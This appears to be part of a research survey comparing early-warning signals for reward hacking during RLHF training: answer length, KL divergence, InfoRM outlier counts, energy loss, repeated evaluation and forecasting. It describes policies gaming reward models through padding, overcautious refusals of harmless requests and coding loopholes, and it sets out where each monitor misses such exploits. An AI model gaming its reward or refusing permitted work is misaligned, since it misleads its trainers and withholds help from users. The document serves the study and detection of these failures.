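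Researchers would have to define a bad run carefully before looking at the results. Suppose quality is flat over 20 checkpoints and each measured win rate has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the 20 win rates will on average be nearly 6 points above the true level, so comparing the best checkpoint with the last would show a decline that never happened. One remedy is to choose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure the decline on another.

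Researchers could choose the alarm threshold on half of the runs and test it on the other half, but the two halves should use different reward models. If both halves used the same reward model, the threshold might only reflect how much length that model rewards. Researchers should test length growth alone, length growth that doesn't level off, and length growth while the share of the reward gain not explained by length shrinks, since these signals could have quite different false-alarm rates.

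The invented example shows why 100 runs would be too few. Its alarm went off in 93% of bad runs and 86% of healthy ones, a difference of under 8 points with a standard error of about 6. Even if a much better alarm went off in only 10% of healthy runs, researchers would need about 140 healthy runs to measure that rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence.

Evaluations should also compare the length alarm with a rule that stops every run at the same step, regardless of length. Such a rule might do well in a setting like that of Rafailov and colleagues, where most of the weakly constrained runs peaked early. If a length alarm can't beat the best fixed stopping point, its lead time reflects only that answers usually grow early and quality usually falls late.

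## How length compares with other warning signals

Response length is very easy to measure, so a signal that takes more work is worth having only if it changes before quality falls, catches exploits that don't affect length, or gives fewer false alarms. No study seems to have compared length with the alternatives on the same training runs, so the evidence for each signal comes from a different experiment.

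### KL divergence

KL divergence is about as easy to track as length. A team that trains with a KL penalty already computes each token's probability under both the policy and the SFT model, so it only has to plot the result.

A very small KL does offer some protection. If quality runs on a scale from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far the average can have moved since training began:

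|change in average quality| ≤ √(KL / 2)

At a KL of 0.02, average quality can't have changed by more than 0.1. At a KL of 2, the limit is 1, which is the whole scale, so the inequality no longer rules out any change.

A limit on KL divergence from the SFT model applies equally to improvement and decline. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to give each of three answers to a prompt, one good, one mediocre and one bad. A policy that gives one answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10% has a KL of 0.46, whether the more likely answer is the good one or the bad one.

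KL also depends on length, because the KL for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. If the policy differs from the SFT model by the same amount at every token, doubling the length doubles the KL. If both rise, the cause may be a single change. Dividing KL by the number of tokens helps separate the two measures.

According to *Evaluation Blindness*, reward and KL together don't reveal a decline, because reward still rises and KL stays within the team's limit, just as in a healthy run. The paper has no experiment of its own on this point and relies on Gao and colleagues' curves. It describes their gold scores as human preferences, although a reward model produced them.

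Those curves support the argument, since the gold score peaked at a different KL for each size of proxy model and no single threshold would have worked. But Zheng and colleagues' collapsed PPO run is a counterexample, because KL changed markedly when reward and human verdicts diverged. KL may be a better sign of a policy's collapse into a few fixed patterns than of a gradual decline. Length also changed in that run, so a developer already watching length would have learned little more from KL.

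The same amount of movement can also help on some prompts and hurt on others. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B against an ordinary reward model, with and without a KL penalty. About half the training prompts tested helpfulness and half tested harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared each policy with a third policy, which had been trained against a different reward model.

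| Prompts | No KL penalty: won / lost | KL penalty: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 6.5% / 69.2% | 27.3% / 25.1% |
| Helpfulness | 20.1% / 40.5% | 12.1% / 63.1% |

Keeping the policy close to the SFT model greatly improved harmlessness but hurt helpfulness. A single KL figure for the whole run would average good changes in the policy with bad ones. Plotting KL separately for each type of prompt would show where the policy had changed, but a developer would still need an evaluation to learn whether it had improved.

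A KL measurement also depends on correct code. *Evaluation Blindness* describes a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. Under one setting, its version of GRPO computed the KL correction with an average over the whole answer instead of a separate value for each token. Loss, reward and benchmark scores looked normal, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification.

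### Outliers in a compressed space

KL counts every change in wording, including changes no reader would care about. Miao and colleagues measure distance in a space that is meant to keep only what matters to raters. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers and predicts the score from that list alone. Its training maximises

(information about the raters' choices) − β × (other information about the answer)

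In practice, the first part is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The second is a penalty that pulls the numbers for every answer towards the same standard bell curve. The model therefore keeps a detail only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

To look for hacking, the researchers compress a set of SFT answers and calculate their mean μ and covariance Σ. For a new answer with compressed form s, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance:

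D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where SFT answers vary little. Suppose SFT answers have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between the two. An answer one unit from the mean in the first direction has D = 1, while an answer one unit away in the second has D = 10. Straight-line distance would treat both answers alike. In a test on Llama2-7B, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from normal ones, while straight-line distance did not.

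If the SFT answers follow a bell curve in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. When each answer is represented by 128 numbers, D² averages 128, and only 1% of SFT answers have a D² above about 168. Miao and colleagues flag answers beyond such a threshold and track the flagged share, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability. In theory this share starts at 1%, but they also apply a further mapping to the numbers and discard extreme SFT answers before fitting the bell curve. A developer should therefore measure the starting share on fresh SFT answers instead of assuming it.

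The researchers tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. Hacked answers consistently lay far from the SFT answers, while normal answers from the trained policies overlapped with the SFT answers. Without that overlap, distance from the SFT model would flag good changes along with bad ones, as KL does.

GPT-4 labeled answers as hacked if they were severely repetitive, refused harmless requests out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Overcautious refusals are often short, so the detector could catch an exploit that a length alarm would miss. However, an answer padded with relevant but unnecessary detail meets none of the three criteria, so the results don't show whether the detector would flag the kind of padding that makes length growth hard to interpret.

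When policies were trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of responses flagged as outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The policies' win rates fell markedly in the later stages of training. Miao and colleagues don't state how many steps separated the rise in outliers from the peak in win rate, so the lead time is unknown.

A count of outliers can reveal a small group of bad answers while the average win rate still looks steady, so there is reason to expect it to give some early warning. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 monitored answers turn bad and the detector flags all of them, raising the flagged share from 1% to 3%. That increase is more than three standard errors. If those answers used to win half of their comparisons and now always lose, the win rate falls by only one point, less than its standard error of 1.6 points.

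The researchers also used the flagged share to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model. Stopping early substantially raised the policy's win rate against its SFT model, on both Anthropic's helpfulness prompts and the AlpacaFarm test set. It also worked better than a full run with a KL penalty. The flagged share therefore rose early enough to be useful for keeping a better model, which nobody seems to have shown for length.

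Still, this evidence comes from one model and two sets of mainly helpfulness prompts, although hacking was more common on harmlessness prompts. Miao and colleagues also don't compare their stopping rule with a fixed stopping point or a length alarm. A length alarm might have done reasonably well, since on Llama2-7B, policies trained against the ordinary reward model hacked more and wrote substantially longer answers than those trained against InfoRM.

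The detector works only in InfoRM's compressed space, which is its main limitation. In an ordinary reward model's internal space, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. A team can keep its own reward model for training, as in the early-stopping test, but it must also train an InfoRM and run every monitored answer through it. Calculating the distance after that takes very little computing.

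Miao and colleagues also penalised the distance during training. This produced the lowest outlier shares, but the penalty itself partly explains a low share, just as a length penalty partly explains a flat length curve. The win rates are better evidence that the penalty helped. On Llama2-7B, the penalised policy beat the unpenalised one in 39.2% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost in 16.3%. The gain on helpfulness prompts was small, with 28.2% won and 24.2% lost.

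### Energy loss

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by several of the same researchers, describes energy loss as a sign of reward hacking inside the policy. Energy is the total size of the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Energy loss is the drop in that total between the input and output of the final layer. The paper offers a proof that an excessive rise in energy loss tends to make answers less relevant to their context.

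The researchers measured energy loss in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B before and after PPO. It was generally higher in the trained models than in their SFT models, and it rose more in hacked answers than in normal ones. EPPO, a modified version of PPO, limits the rise, and its results no longer included hacked answers with very high energy loss.

Like KL and length, energy loss also rises in normal answers, so a developer would need a threshold that separates ordinary increases from excessive ones, and the right threshold may differ between models. The comparison shows that energy loss differs between hacked and normal answers, but not that it rises before quality falls. Measuring it requires access to the policy's activations but no extra model, so it would be easy to add to the timing experiment that length also needs.

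### Repeated evaluation

Developers can also keep measuring quality directly. In simulation, *EvalStop* stopped a run whenever its evaluation score fell twice in a row. This rule caught 99.3% of the runs with reward hacking (recall), and 98.3% of the runs it stopped had reward hacking (precision).

In the 60% of simulated RLHF runs with reward hacking, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined. In the other 40%, the healthy runs, it kept improving, with some noise. Simpler rules did much worse. Stopping every run at the halfway point caught all the hacking runs but also 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of the hacking runs and 24.7% of the healthy ones.

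The very low false-alarm rate depends on the healthy runs continuing to improve. Real runs often reach a plateau, where the score changes only because of noise. Three independent readings from a plateau are in descending order one time in six. Over six such evaluations, the two-falls rule would stop about 52% of runs. Stopping may do little harm if the run would not have improved further, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that the policy was hacking its reward.

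Because EvalStop waits for a decline, its savings depend on how often it evaluates. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, a run that peaks at 60% shows its first decline at 75% and its second at 90%, so the rule saves only the last 10% of the run. Across the simulated workload, this schedule saved 9.9% of the planned computing, compared with 24% when evaluating after every 5% of training and less than 1% when evaluating after every 30%.

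If a warning comes late, the developer loses computing time but not the good model, because the scheduler keeps the best checkpoint. When checkpoints are inexpensive to store, an early warning therefore mostly saves computing and evaluation costs.

The rule's reliability depends on the evaluation it uses. If the win rate isn't length-controlled, padding may keep it high, and the two falls the rule requires may never occur. The length curve could help decide when to run evaluations, with sparse checks while length is steady and frequent ones while it climbs. This saves money only if length stays steady in a fair share of runs, and it should not replace regular checks.

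### Forecasting before training

*SimHack* produces a warning before a run starts. Its 325 coding runs used environments with two known loopholes. The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first step when at least half of the sampled answers exploit a loophole.

The simulator sorts answers to each prompt into correct, hacking and other, and tracks the probability of each. It learns from earlier runs how each batch of results changes those probabilities, including how successful hacking on one problem affects the probabilities for others. The researchers fitted it on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then forecast when hacking would begin for eight unseen recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The median error was 11.3%, about half the 23.5% error from estimating onset with five real runs of the same recipe, presumably because onset varies so much between runs.

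The initial hacking rate predicted onset poorly, partly because some policies rarely used a loophole before training but then discovered it and amplified it quickly. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem all affected when hacking began, and moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. The researchers used the simulator to search for a better problem order and trained 96.6% longer without hacking.

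These exploits are in code, where a detector can label a program that uses a known loophole. Padding is harder to label because it comes in degrees and readers disagree about it. A similar forecast for preference training would first need a reliable way to label padded or flattering answers.

Still, if the finding about initial rates in these coding runs carries over to preference training, the SFT model's reward-length correlation won't by itself predict when padding will become widespread.

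### Reading signals together

Teams watch several metrics at once. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They plotted response length, reward, entropy and the average probability of the chosen tokens. To judge whether a run was deteriorating, they typically used length together with accuracy on validation problems. They used no KL penalty because they expected a reasoning model to move far from its starting point.

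In their experiments, neither length nor reward was enough on its own as a warning signal. Length sometimes stagnated or fell for considerable periods, so a pause in its growth didn't mean training had failed. Reward rose steadily in most experiments, but its final value often had little correlation with validation accuracy, even though the reward came from checking answers rather than from a learned preference model.

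Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Very low entropy means the policy has nearly stopped exploring, while Yu and colleagues associate very high entropy with gibberish and repetition. Averaging the loss within each answer weakens the penalty on each token of a long, bad answer. When they trained this way, length and entropy both rose unhealthily. Giving every token equal weight made the growth in length healthier, but raised the score on a maths competition only from 41 to 42.

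Zheng and colleagues' collapsed chat model also wrote longer answers, but it had become more certain of each next word, whereas certainty fell in the other case. Length showed that something had changed in both cases, and entropy or perplexity could help a developer tell whether the policy was becoming disordered or settling into a few fixed patterns. Training already produces the answers and probabilities needed for both measurements, so the pair is attractive to one with little money for evaluation.

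Requiring two signals to agree can also reduce false alarms if their errors are independent. If each goes off in 20% of healthy runs, both go off in only 4%. But this lowers the detection rate, since two signals that each catch 80% of bad runs will both go off in only 64% of them. Length and KL tend to rise together, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between length and an independent measure of quality.

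The *DAPO* practice comes from one team, which did not test it against other ways of monitoring. It also comes from training on maths, where software can check each validation answer at little cost. In preference training, the nearest equivalent to validation accuracy is a win rate judged by people or a strong model, which costs more and is noisier. The cheaper signals are most useful for deciding which answers to read and when to run that evaluation.

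| Signal | Cost | What it misses | Sensible response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Almost none | Exploits that don't lengthen answers; the difference between padding and useful detail | Read the answers that grew most, then evaluate with length controlled |
| KL divergence | Almost none if training already uses a KL penalty | Whether the movement improved the answers | Check KL per token and by type of prompt, then evaluate |
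| Entropy | Almost none | Exploits written in fluent, varied text | Look for gibberish, repetition or fixed patterns |
| InfoRM outliers | Training a second reward model and running answers through it | Possibly padding with relevant detail | Read the flagged answers and save a checkpoint |
| Energy loss | Recording the policy's activations | Unknown; normal answers also show a rise | Compare with a healthy run and read the highest-scoring cases |
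| Repeated evaluation | High, especially with human raters | Decline that has not begun; flaws that the judge shares | Confirm on fresh prompts, then return to the best checkpoint |
| Forecast before training | Several earlier runs with labelled hacking | Exploits that nobody has labelled | Change the training recipe before starting |
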